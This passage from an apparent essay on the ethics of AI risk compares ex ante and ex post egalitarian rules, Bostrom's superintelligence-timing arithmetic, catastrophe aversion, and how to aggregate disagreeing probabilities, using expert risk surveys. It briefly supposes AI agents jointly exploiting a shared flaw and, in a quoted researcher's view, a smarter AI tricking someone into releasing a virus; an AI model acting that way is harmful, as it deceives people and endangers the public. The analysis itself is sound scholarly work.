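Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, blames the inconsistency on the assumption that people should ignore a risk once it is over. Machina imagines a mother who has one present for two children and would rather draw lots than choose between them. The child who loses the draw has already had an even chance, and the mother can take this into account and keep to the result.

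The formula supports this if the planner evaluates complete plans from the beginning. With the square root as f:

| Plan | A's chance | B's chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once and accept the result | ½ | ½ | 1.41 |
| Toss again if A wins | ¼ | ¾ | 1.37 |
| Toss twice and accept the later result | ½ | ½ | 1.41 |

Tossing again only when A wins gives B an unfair advantage, and always tossing twice achieves nothing more than tossing once. If another toss has any downside, the best plan is to accept the result of the first.

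So ex ante egalitarians can be consistent over time, but only by giving weight to chances that no longer exist. They must also decide how far back to look. If every past chance counts, Harsanyi's great lottery of life may count too, and then B is not entitled to a toss. If only lotteries that somebody deliberately held count, the rule depends on procedures as well as prospects, and Adler and Sanchirico are right that it goes beyond welfare. This seems acceptable, since Diamond's example was about procedure. Fleurbaey and colleagues agree that ex ante egalitarians can be consistent over time, but consider the egalitarians' violation of dominance more serious.

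### Four people in a hundred

Suppose that in the worked example, 100 people share the gains from the AI population equally, and the loss, if it happens, lowers the welfare of four of them by 100 units each. In one version, the AI population always endangers the same four people, for instance because its agents manage only those people's savings. In the other, the four are picked at random when the loss occurs. The table gives each person's expected change in welfare.

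| Length of run | Same four: each of the other 96 | Same four: each of the four | Drawn by lot: each of the 100 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | +0.21 | −2.56 | +0.10 | +9.9 |
| 20 years | +0.60 | −18.5 | −0.16 | −16.2 |

Over seven years, the lot gives all 100 people a better prospect than they would have without the population, so the ex ante Pareto principle supports running the population. If the same four people bear the risk, each of them has a complaint roughly 12 times as large as the benefit anyone else would forgo. An ex ante contractualist would therefore reject that version, despite its positive total. If the other 96 gave up about half their gains, they could cover the four people's expected loss, and the objection would disappear.

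A mild concern for equal prospects would not rule out placing the risk on the same four. If everyone starts with 100 units of welfare, the square-root rule gives a score of 1,000 with no AI population, 1,000.493 when the same four bear the risk and 1,000.496 when chance picks them. Picking by chance scores higher, which matches Diamond's ranking, but both versions score higher than having no AI population.

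The identities of the four might also be fixed but unknown, as with the Californian who has the genetic predisposition. For example, a flaw shared by several AI systems might affect four customers' accounts. Going by what people know, every customer faces the same risk until an investigation identifies the four, so an operator could avoid complaints by not investigating. Steuwer's version removes this incentive, because the four can object to the risk they really face, whether or not anyone has discovered it.

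Diamond's objection therefore supports a claim about who should be exposed to danger. If somebody must face a possible loss, and nobody has a special reason to bear it, it is unfair to always choose the same people. But his two options have the same total in every outcome, so we can't infer from the example how large a total risk is acceptable. An operator could fully answer the complaint about the fixed four by rotating the danger among all 100 people, without lowering the hazard or the loss of 400 units. Over 20 years, the lot is fairer than the fixed four, yet everyone would be better off in expectation without the AI population.

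In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) separates what is fair from what one should do, using a case where someone can save either five people or one. He thinks tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose, but that one should save the five because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. Similarly, an operator might have to choose between an AI population that always endangers the same four people and one that endangers 40 people drawn by lot, with the same hazard and the same loss for each victim. Drawing lots is fairer, but the expected loss is ten times as large, and Diamond's example gives no reason to accept the larger loss.

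## The case for judging the distribution in every possible outcome

Drawing lots distributes the risk from an AI population more fairly, but it doesn't change how the loss is distributed when it happens. In the worked example, four people out of 100 lose everything and the other 96 lose nothing, whether the four were picked by chance or had always faced the risk. Anyone who objects to that result, and not only to how the four came to bear it, has to judge the distribution of welfare in each possible outcome.

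### Overruling a unanimous choice

Adler and Sanchirico open their defence of the ex post approach with a policymaker who must decide whether to encourage a new technology, such as the car or a vaccine, that will make most people better off but kill a few. They ask whether the policymaker should worry less about inequality if everyone had the same chance of being killed. On the ex post view the answer is no, because some people are certain to die while others benefit, even though no one knows who will die.

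An ex post planner scores the distribution in each outcome with a formula that favours equality, then averages the scores by probability:

W = Σₛ πₛ [f(U₁ₛ) + f(U₂ₛ) + … + f(Uₙₛ)]

As in the ex ante formula, f rises more and more slowly, but here it applies to what each person ends up with instead of what each person can expect. In the earlier example, a gamble gives either Janet or John 900 units, and a sure policy gives each of them 400. With the square root as f, the gamble scores 30 whoever wins, and the sure policy scores 40. The planner chooses the sure policy, although it gives each person 50 units less in expectation.

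This conflict doesn't depend on using the square root. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every ex post rule that favours equality will sometimes choose an option that gives everybody a worse prospect, provided that the rule treats people alike and its scores vary continuously.

1. Take a gamble that only shuffles fixed welfare levels among people, with every arrangement equally likely. Janet and John's gamble is one. Each person can expect the average, which is 450.
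2. Compare it with a policy that gives everyone 450 for certain. The total is the same and the inequality has gone, so any rule that favours equality scores this policy higher.
3. Take a little from everyone. If the amount is small enough, the policy still scores higher than the gamble, but everyone now expects less than 450.

Under the square-root rule the "little" can be almost 225 units, half of what each person expected.

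Compensation after the event could remove the conflict. If the winner could give half of the 900 units to the loser without waste, both would have 450 and everyone would favour the gamble. But some of what is transferred is usually lost. Suppose, as in one of Adler and Sanchirico's illustrations, that only a third of what the winner gives up reaches the loser. An ex post planner then does best by taking 225 units from the winner, which leaves one person with 675 and the other with 75. This scores 34.6, still below 40. Compensation for a catastrophe caused by AI would also require winners numerous and rich enough to pay it.

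Adler and Sanchirico accept the conflict because, as already mentioned, neither Janet nor John considers the gap between them. They add that the planner never overrules unanimity about actual results, since one person does better with the gamble and the other does worse however it turns out.

This defence fails when people win or lose together. Suppose Janet and John have an even chance of both gaining 900 units or both gaining nothing. No inequality can arise, and both prefer the gamble to a certain 400. Yet the square-root rule gives the gamble an average score of 30 and the certain 400 a score of 40. The rule adds caution that has nothing to do with inequality. Adler and Sanchirico discuss the same problem in an economy with one inhabitant, Robinson Crusoe, where the planner would refuse risks that Crusoe wants to take.

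Adler and Sanchirico offer two responses. People who think extra welfare matters less, morally, when it goes to someone who already has more may accept that morality calls for more caution than individuals show. For everyone else, they recommend rules that weight people by their rank, such as one that counts the worse-off person's welfare twice. Under that rule, the gamble with one winner scores 900 and the sure policy 1,200, but the gamble that Janet and John share scores 1,350 on average, so the planner prefers it, as they do.

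### Replacing each outcome with an equal one

Fleurbaey gives a general recipe for rules that care about inequality without adding this extra caution. It uses the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome, which is the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. The rule takes the expected value of that level:

W = Σₛ πₛ f⁻¹( [f(U₁ₛ) + … + f(Uₙₛ)] / n )

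Here f⁻¹ is the inverse of f, so if f is the square root, f⁻¹ is squaring. For an outcome in which Janet has 900 and John has nothing, the average of the square roots is 15 and the equally distributed equivalent is 225. The sure policy, at 400, is therefore better than the gamble with one winner. If they win or lose together, the equivalent is 900 or 0, which averages 450, so the gamble is better than the sure policy.

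The formula follows from three conditions:

- **Unanimity without risk.** If two options have certain results and everyone is better off under one of them, that option is better.
- **Dominance**, the principle that Diamond's coin toss violates: an option that is at least as good in every possible outcome is at least as good overall.
- **Unanimity about equal risks.** If, in every outcome, everyone is exactly as well off as everyone else, society should follow the expected welfare that they all share.

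The argument starts by replacing the distribution in each outcome of an option with its equally distributed equivalent. Unanimity without risk ensures that this equivalent is unique. By dominance, the replacement leaves the option exactly as good. Everyone is now equal in every outcome, so by unanimity about equal risks, society must rank the option by the expected value of the common level, which is the formula. The argument also requires that small changes in welfare make only small differences to the ranking, but it does not assume that society maximises expected utility. The plain average of everyone's welfare also meets the three conditions, since it is the case where f is a straight line.

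Ex ante egalitarians violate dominance. Fleurbaey illustrates this with climate change that either benefits the far north and south and harms the tropics, or does the reverse. To put numbers on this, suppose two regions each have 100 units of welfare now, and climate change will leave one with 180 and the other with 30, with each region equally likely to gain. Each region's expected welfare is then 105, so the ex ante square-root rule scores climate change higher than the status quo, 20.5 against 20. But the actual distribution will score 18.9 whichever region gains, so the ex ante rule favours a change that is certain to make the world worse by the same square-root standard.

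Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares our values and already knows what will happen. We would obviously follow this adviser's recommendation. Here we can work out the recommendation without knowing which scenario is true, because the adviser would reject climate change in both.

The same idea supports the earlier argument that a planner may overrule people who agree on a gamble, because somebody is bound to lose it. If a coin toss will give 4 units to Ann or Bob and nothing to the other, an impartial evaluator already knows the final distribution and doesn't need to know who wins. But somebody is also bound to win, so Fleurbaey has to give priority to the informed preference of whoever ends up worse off, and that won't persuade anyone who starts with no concern for equality. The argument does explain when the ex ante Pareto principle should still apply. If Ann and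 Bob will both get 4 or both get nothing, the evaluator knows no more than they do about the final distribution and has no grounds to overrule them.

In the worked example, the rule makes a large difference when the loss falls on few people. If everyone starts with 100 units and four people lose all of theirs, the equally distributed equivalent falls by about 7.5 units, compared with 4 if everyone shared the loss equally, so 400 lost units count as roughly 750. The best length of run drops from seven years to about four. If the population runs for ten years and chance picks the four victims, everyone's prospect is about 0.085 units better than without the population. Fleurbaey's rule still ranks the ten-year run below having no AI population, with a score of 99.90 against 100, even though all 100 people have a better prospect with the run.

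### A 97% risk of killing everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has supplied a more extreme case. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today would gain from the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and notes that 170,000 people already die every day. People now have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes that new medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of universal death, launching now raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, when

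(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97.1%. At a risk of 97%, each person can expect 42 years instead of 40.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would then be rated exactly as good as a 97% chance of killing everyone. The commenter thought nearly everybody would find the certain version horrible.

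The shared gamble is a 97% chance that everyone dies, and the certain sacrifice is the certain death of 97% of people, chosen by lot. In both, each person has a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. The table measures welfare in years of remaining life, treats 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lengths, and uses the square root wherever a rule needs a curved function.

| Rule | No launch | Shared gamble | Certain sacrifice | Better than no launch |
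|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total, per person | 40 | 42 | 42 | both |
| Individual prospects: square root of each person's expected years | 6.32 | 6.48 | 6.48 | both |
| Expected sum of square roots, per person | 6.32 | 1.12 | 1.12 | neither |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 40 | 42 | 1.26 | shared gamble only |
| Expected square root of the average | 6.32 | 1.12 | 6.48 | certain sacrifice only |

For the certain sacrifice, Fleurbaey's rule takes the average square root of people's years, 0.03 × √1,400 or about 1.12, and squares it. The rule in the last row averages people's years in each outcome, takes the square root of that average, and only then applies the probabilities. It gives no weight to inequality but heavily penalises outcomes in which people as a whole do badly.

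The verdicts differ because a rule can apply caution to differences between people within an outcome, as Fleurbaey's rule does, or to differences between outcomes, as the rule in the last row does. The expected sum of square roots applies it to both, since the square root of Fleurbaey's equivalent is the average of the square roots. This is why the standard ex post rule rejected the gamble that Janet and John both wanted to share.

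These verdicts also hold when we count the years people have already lived. If everyone is 33, the possible lifespans are 33, 73 and 1,433 years, and Fleurbaey's rule scores the shared gamble at 75, no launch at 73 and the certain sacrifice at 45. The verdicts in the other four rows don't change either.

The square root is a mild safeguard, though. Under Fleurbaey's rule with remaining years, a guaranteed sacrifice beats no launch as long as it kills less than about 83% of people, because the survivors each get 1,400 years. Anyone who objects to killing even half of humanity for this purpose needs a much stronger aversion to inequality, or an objection to killing that doesn't depend on distributions. An extreme egalitarian, who looks only at the worst-off person in each outcome, would reject sacrificing even one person but would favour the shared gamble at a risk of 97%, since the worst-off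 person can then expect 42 years.

### Bostrom's own adjustments, and his critics

Bostrom adjusts the simple comparison because few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. This suggests that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. He models this with a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of research in health economics; the square root has a curvature of 0.5. This lowers the largest acceptable risk from 97% to about 93% when the choice is between launching now and never launching. His fuller models also let safety improve while people wait, discount future years, and allow life after the launch to be better as well as longer. In these models, the curvature lengthens the best delay somewhat but doesn't change the general picture.

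People apply this caution to their own lives, so it is already in the numbers before any rule combines different people's welfare. If people do value years this way, they will refuse the 97% gamble themselves, and Fleurbaey's rule will respect their refusal. The rules would then disagree about the shared gamble and the certain sacrifice in the same way at a risk of 92%.

Bostrom also considers giving priority to the worse off, and concludes that it favours launching superintelligence earlier. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and more to gain. By his formula, the highest risk worth accepting is 99.3% for someone with 10 years left and 95.7% for someone with 60. Older people also have less time to wait for a safer launch. He examines several ways to decide who is worse off, such as counting the years a person has left or the total length of their life. One view favours waiting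 much longer because it holds that people gain little from living past about seventy, so the young have the most to lose from an early catastrophe. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks extra years seem worthless mainly when they bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

All of this gives priority to people who are badly off without superintelligence. An ex post egalitarian gives priority to whoever is worst off in each outcome, which is everyone if the launch fails. Under the expected sum of square roots, priority lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 83%. So "priority to the worse off" can count for or against the launch, depending on whether we identify the worse off before or after the danger has passed.

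In reply to the commenter, Bostrom said that his simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy and does not show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out distribution and the falling value of extra years. He suggested that killing a random part of humanity might differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers matched. He added that some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Their objection to unequal outcomes is a reason to think the certain sacrifice is worse than the shared gamble, as it is under Fleurbaey's rule. The commenter thought the sacrifice was better, because the surviving 3% could have descendants.

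The commenter added that the problem also affects Bostrom's more elaborate models, and one of Bostrom's formulas supports this. If the risk of universal death is 50% today and safety work cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch is in nearly nine years, when the risk is still about 32%. The formula gives the same answer if about a third of people are instead certain to die, so anyone who accepts it must either accept launching in both cases or explain why they differ.

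Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to the framework more than to the arithmetic. Bostrom's models count only people alive today, although much of his earlier work stressed the importance of vast numbers of future people. Bostrom states this restriction openly and says the models do not by themselves support any policy. Haggstrom regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers may well take literally.

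Haggstrom also objects that the models use well-being in place of people's preferences. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

The point about consent also weakens the appeal of the ex ante Pareto principle. Adler and Sanchirico note that an option can improve everyone's expected welfare without anyone voting on it, so the principle is less democratic than it sounds. If most people would refuse a 97% risk of death for a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life, then either they care about things other than length of life or they are mistaken about their own interests. Bostrom allows for both possibilities. A planner who launched against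 their wishes could not claim to be respecting a unanimous choice.

### Spreading risk and avoiding catastrophe

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued that concern for equality conflicts with fear of catastrophe, even though both favour caution. According to Fleurbaey, Keeney's point was that avoiding catastrophes means concentrating risk on a few people, which violates the most basic idea of equity in sharing risk.

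For example, suppose a project creates a total risk of death of 20%, which a planner can either place entirely on one of two people or split into an independent 10% risk for each.

| | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person faces 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Each faces 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 |

Sharing the risk equally is fairer, but it creates a 1% chance that both die. If we fear catastrophes, and so think two deaths are more than twice as bad as one, we have a reason to put the whole risk on one person. For any two independent risks *p* and *q* with a fixed sum, the chance that both people die, *p* × *q*, is largest when the risks are equal. So anyone who always prefers equal risks must sometimes prefer a higher chance of multiple deaths.

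The conflict depends on the two risks being independent. If a lottery decides which of the two people bears the entire 20% risk, each has a 10% chance of dying and they never die together. If one event would kill both or neither, each can still face a 10% risk, but the chance that both die is also 10%. Risks from an AI population whose members share flaws are more like this second case, so equal exposure could come with a far greater danger of catastrophe than the table suggests.

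Under Fleurbaey's rule, other things being equal, it is better for people to lose together than separately. Suppose each of two people has 100 units of welfare and a 50% chance of losing all of it.

| How the risks combine | Expected total | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of them loses everything | 100 | 25 |
| The two risks are independent | 100 | 37.5 |
| Both lose everything or neither does | 100 | 50 |

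The expected total, the ex ante rule and the expected sum of square roots each give the same value in all three cases. Fleurbaey thinks these rules should give extra weight to a hazard that is sure to kill somebody. He acknowledges that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills everyone or no one to independent risks. He attributes the contrary intuition to a worry that a catastrophe for one generation would endanger the next, and says that an evaluator should address this worry by including future people in the calculation. He also notes that the chance that nobody dies is highest when people can only die together.

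The effect is strong only when a loss takes most of what people have and reaches a large part of the population. If the 100 people who each have a 1% chance of losing 4 units start with 100 units each, the expected cost under Fleurbaey's rule is 0.0404 units per person when the losses are independent and 0.0400 when they come together. An evaluator who followed the rule would pay almost nothing to get one pattern instead of the other, and would see no reason to pay for a wider variety of AI models merely to stop customers from losing money on the same day. Variety could still be worth paying for if it made a loss less likely or left more people able to help the victims. When the possible loss is the death of nearly everybody, as in Bostrom's case, the preference for a shared fate determines the verdict.

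I doubt that most egalitarians would welcome this consequence.

### The dead and the unborn

Fleurbaey's approval of the shared gamble depends on whom the evaluator counts. Suppose we include, for each living person, one person who died at 40. Using whole lifespans, not launching then scores 55.3 and the shared gamble 50.0, so not launching now ranks higher. If the launch succeeds, the living will have 1,433 years each while the dead will still have had 40, and this inequality lowers the score for success. Yet nobody can do anything for the dead, and their lives seem irrelevant to a choice that affects only the living.

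Fleurbaey proves that this problem is hard to escape. Suppose that people who face no risk should have no influence when a group of equals decides whether to take a risk together. Combined with dominance, this requirement allows only rules that add up people's expected welfare, which leaves no room for aversion to inequality even when nothing is uncertain. He calls the result a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general. Leaving out the dead would make the verdict depend on the date of the evaluation. Fleurbaey defends some concern for past generations as reasonable. Under some versions of his rule, future people may take any shared risk as long as they are sure to remain better off than their ancestors. The rule calls for caution when bad luck could leave them worse off, which resembles familiar principles of sustainability.

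Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016), in *Fair management of social risk*, reach a similar conclusion when they apply a related criterion to climate catastrophes. Their evaluator can be willing to pay more than a utilitarian to prevent a catastrophe that would leave people worse off than the current generation, but less to prevent one that would still leave them better off. A preference for correlated loss among people living at the same time can therefore go together with a strong aversion to catastrophe, because a catastrophe that leaves one generation worse off than the last creates inequality between them.

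Extinction is different, because it leaves no later generation to be worse off. Fleurbaey's framework assumes a fixed population, and Bostrom sets future people aside, so neither settles what their absence would cost. Suppose we add up everyone's years and count future lives as well. Let *F* be the number of future years, per person alive today, that humanity's survival would bring. Assume that humanity would survive without the launch, and that the 3% left by the certain sacrifice could rebuild a full population. The totals per person are then

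- no launch: 40 + *F*
- shared gamble: 0.03 × (1,400 + *F*) = 42 + 0.03*F*
- certain sacrifice: 42 + *F*

The shared gamble is worse than not launching once *F* exceeds about two years, and a single future generation would provide many times that. The certain sacrifice remains two years better than not launching. Counting future people in the expected total therefore favours the certain sacrifice and rejects the shared gamble, as the catastrophe-averse rule does. Fleurbaey's rule, applied only to the living, gives the opposite verdict on each launch. Anyone who wants to reject both launches has to care about future people and about inequality among the people alive now.

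## Whose probabilities should count

Every view discussed so far except realised welfare needs probabilities, and in the examples we have assumed that everyone agrees on them. Bostrom's calculation, for instance, applies a single risk of universal death to everybody. In practice people disagree widely about such risks, so what someone can expect from an AI population depends on whether we use that person's probabilities, an expert's or some kind of average.

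### Why society cannot defer to everyone

Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that society cannot simply defer to people who disagree about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato set out the result for two people, using three requirements:

1. Each person maximises expected utility, using their own probabilities.
2. Society also maximises expected utility, using one set of probabilities.
3. If at least one person prefers an option and nobody prefers the alternative, society prefers it too.

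When the two people want different things but agree about at least one pair of options, the three requirements can all hold only if both people give every event the same probability.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that interest rates will rise this year, and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. Society can give Ann one unit of welfare if rates rise, or one unit if they don't. Ann prefers the first offer and Ben is unaffected, so society must prefer it too. If a unit for Ann is worth the same to society either way, society must think that rates will probably rise. But if society makes the same two offers to Ben, he prefers the second, so by the same reasoning society must think that rates probably won't rise.

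Mongin's proof does not need options that affect only one person. As in Harsanyi's theorem, society's value for an option must be a weighted sum of individual expected utilities. With two people and two events, that sum has four terms, each of which is one person's utility in one event multiplied by that person's probability for it. Society's expected utility has only two terms, one for each event. The two expressions can match for every option only if the four terms reduce to two. This happens if the two people have the same probabilities, if they have the same utilities, or if one of them has zero weight.

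Allowing society to depart from expected utility doesn't help much. Mongin and Pivato report that the conflict remains even if society keeps only the much weaker principle of dominance.

Another way out is to let the value of an outcome depend on the event that produced it. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, explain that if society follows both people's preferences, it must then favour Ann when rates rise and Ben when they don't, merely because each predicted that event. Sometimes the value of an outcome does depend on the event. Mongin and Pivato suggest that if the greenhouse effect had nearly destroyed life on Earth, an observer might no longer care about differences in income that would normally matter. But if values can vary freely with events, society's choices no longer reveal its probabilities, because we can't tell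 whether it thinks an event is likely or merely cares more about what happens in it.

That leaves the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires us to respect unanimous preferences. It gives people's factual beliefs the same authority as their values. People have a strong claim to decide what is good for them, but this does not make them authorities on factual questions such as interest rates.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

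*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two people who both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning and would be happy to win. The ex ante Pareto principle therefore supports the duel, although at least one of them is badly wrong. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because they agree to fight only when their disagreement about who is likely to win offsets their disagreement about who should win.

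AI systems could produce the same pattern on a large scale. Suppose two groups of investors, A and B, are deciding whether to let AI agents trade on their behalf. If interest rates rise, the trades will move 10 units of welfare from B to A. If rates do not rise, 10 units will move from A to B. Running the agents costs each group 1 unit. Group A thinks there is an 80% chance that rates will rise, and B thinks there is an 80% chance that they won't. Each group therefore expects

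0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = +5

Both groups support the deployment, but one will gain 9 units and the other will lose 11, so together they lose 2 units whatever happens to interest rates. An official who cared only about total welfare could reject the deployment without a view on interest rates.

Cheaper and faster trading in this market would make matters worse, because the groups could place more of these bets and pay the cost each time. Yet anyone who judged the market by how willingly people used it would think it a success.

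One response is to ignore what people expect and have society apply its own probabilities to their welfare in each outcome. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Hild, Jeffrey and Risse that an outcome in one description may be an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, if the trades paid out in shares, "A receives the shares" would look like an outcome until we asked what the shares would be worth. A society that kept adding detail could keep switching between two options indefinitely. The other proposed repairs keep some respect for unanimity.

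### Repairs that discount bets

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would respect unanimous preferences only when the options depend on events to which everyone gives the same probability. People give different probabilities to interest rate outcomes, so the investors' agreement carries no weight. If individuals and society all maximise expected utility, this restricted principle implies that society should value outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities and use a weighted average of their probabilities. If both groups' welfare counts equally, society will reject the deployment whichever average it uses, because total welfare is −2 in both events.

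In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) propose a test that avoids choosing between people's beliefs. It compares the options under every probability between the groups' estimates. If *p* is the probability that rates rise, A's expected gain from the deployment is 20*p* − 11 units and B's is 9 − 20*p*. The total is −2 for every *p*, so the deployment is worse whoever is right about interest rates.

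*No-Betting Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a rule that counts a unanimous preference only if everyone would prefer the option under some shared set of probabilities, even if nobody actually holds them. Group A gains in expectation only if *p* is above 0.55, and B only if *p* is below 0.45. No shared probability could make both groups want the deployment, so their agreement is a bet that depends on their holding different probabilities.

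These tests differ more clearly if the deployment has some real benefit. Suppose the agents save each group 1 unit of effort instead of adding 1 unit, while the bet stays the same.

| Test | Each group pays 1 unit | Each group gains 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's own beliefs | Accept: each expects +5 | Accept: each expects +7 |
| Respect unanimity only where beliefs are shared | No verdict | No verdict |
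| Belief-neutral test, total welfare | Reject: total is −2 | Accept: total is +2 |
| No-betting rule | No verdict | Accept: both gain if *p* is 0.5 |

Of the three repairs, only the belief-neutral test is enough by itself to reject the harmful version. To use it, at least in this simple form, officials must be able to compare one group's gains with the other's losses. The no-betting rule doesn't require this comparison, but it only removes support for a bad bet and gives no grounds for stopping it.

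Hayashi and Lombardi describe a stricter condition from Gayer and co-authors, which requires everyone to have an expected gain under each person's beliefs. Neither version of the deployment meets it, because B has an expected loss under A's probabilities. The condition is too strict if the deployment brings a real benefit and the groups can bear losing the bet, but it may be appropriate when losing would ruin people.

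All these repairs start from people's stated beliefs, which may ignore what others know. Mongin and Pivato give an example in which two people start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. We can apply their numbers to an AI population that has started behaving oddly. Investigators think there are three possible causes: a harmless software update (49%), agents jointly exploiting a shared flaw (2%) or a harmless change in customers' habits (49%). One laboratory then discovers that customers' habits have not changed, and another that there was no software update.

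| | Software update | Shared flaw | Customers' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Second laboratory | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| Average of the two | 48% | 4% | 48% |

Both laboratories are 96% sure that the cause is harmless. They agree about the only probability that matters, so all the repairs would respect their joint decision to continue. But their combined evidence rules out every cause except the shared flaw, and averaging their probabilities loses this information. Shared beliefs can also be wrong when nobody has private information, as in Meng's model, where everyone's estimate of the danger falls during quiet periods. So officials should ask the laboratories for their evidence before relying on their agreement or on an average of their estimates.

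### Disagreement about the danger itself

The repairs are less useful when people disagree about a danger they all share. The population in the earlier example adds 3 units a year and might cause a loss of 400. Suppose two equal groups, optimists and pessimists, share the gains and the loss. Optimists put this year's hazard at 0.2%, and pessimists put it at 2%. The break-even point is 0.75%, so optimists expect a net gain of 2.2 units across both groups this year, while pessimists expect a net loss of 5.

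No one is betting against anyone else, and there is no unanimous preference that the repairs would discount. The belief-neutral test does not help either, because the population is worth running at the lower hazard but not at the higher one. An average can settle the matter, but only after someone chooses the weights. Society should run the population if it gives the pessimists less than about 31% of the weight, and stop it otherwise.

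The two groups could agree by turning their disagreement into a bet. If the optimists promise to bear the whole loss, the pessimists gain 1.5 units for certain and the optimists expect 1.5 − 0.8 = +0.7. Everyone now supports running the population, and the no-betting rule endorses this, since both groups would gain if they all believed the optimists' figure. But the hazard is unchanged, and if the pessimists are right, the optimists have accepted an expected loss of 6.5 units. The promise is also worthless if the loss leaves the optimists unable to pay, which is likely in the worst catastrophes.

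Estimates of real AI risks differ enough that whose probabilities should count is a practical problem. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial press, describes a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026. In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading AI venues estimated the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. For the general question, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Only 10% of those invited responded, and the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who publish less at these venues.

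To compare such figures with the break-even point, we can convert them to yearly rates by spreading the risk evenly over 75 years. A total risk of 10% is then about 0.14% a year, and 25% is about 0.38%. The break-even rate of 0.75% a year would add up to about 43%. On this assumption, at least three quarters of the researchers gave estimates below the break-even point. Some other estimates are well above it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that Evan Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, which is over 1% a year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeats prominent individuals' estimates, which run from 46% to 99.9%, but notes that many experts give no time frame and that they define "doom" differently.

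These comparisons depend on the worked example's loss of 400 units, which equals 133 years of gains. Extinction could be much worse. If the loss were 4,000 units, the break-even hazard would be 0.075%, and even the researcher with the median estimate should reject the population. Two people who agree about the probability can therefore reach different verdicts if they disagree about how bad extinction would be.

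Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% over five years, or 12% if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a much higher threshold, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its median expert, surveyed in May and June 2026, gave AI a 1% chance of causing this by 2030 if AI progress is rapid.

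The speed of progress also matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of such a catastrophe were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid case, these figures imply a hazard of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year afterwards. The hazard in the worked example keeps rising, so someone who accepts these forecasts would not expect the example to describe the rest of the century. But the hazard to a particular AI population can rise even if the overall danger falls because, for instance, society gets better at preventing accidents. The medians also come from separate questions, so there may be no single expert who expects this pattern.

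Experts can often give reasons for their different estimates. Scripps News quotes Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, who finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI system tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the attempt would probably fail because the steps have to happen in exactly the right order and under the right conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, some participants expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, while others were less confident. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects more generally that scientific claims must be open to being proved or disproved. A 10% chance of a single event is hard to disprove, but people can test Larsen's and Xing's reasons, so a disagreement about laboratory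 work is easier to resolve than one about a percentage.

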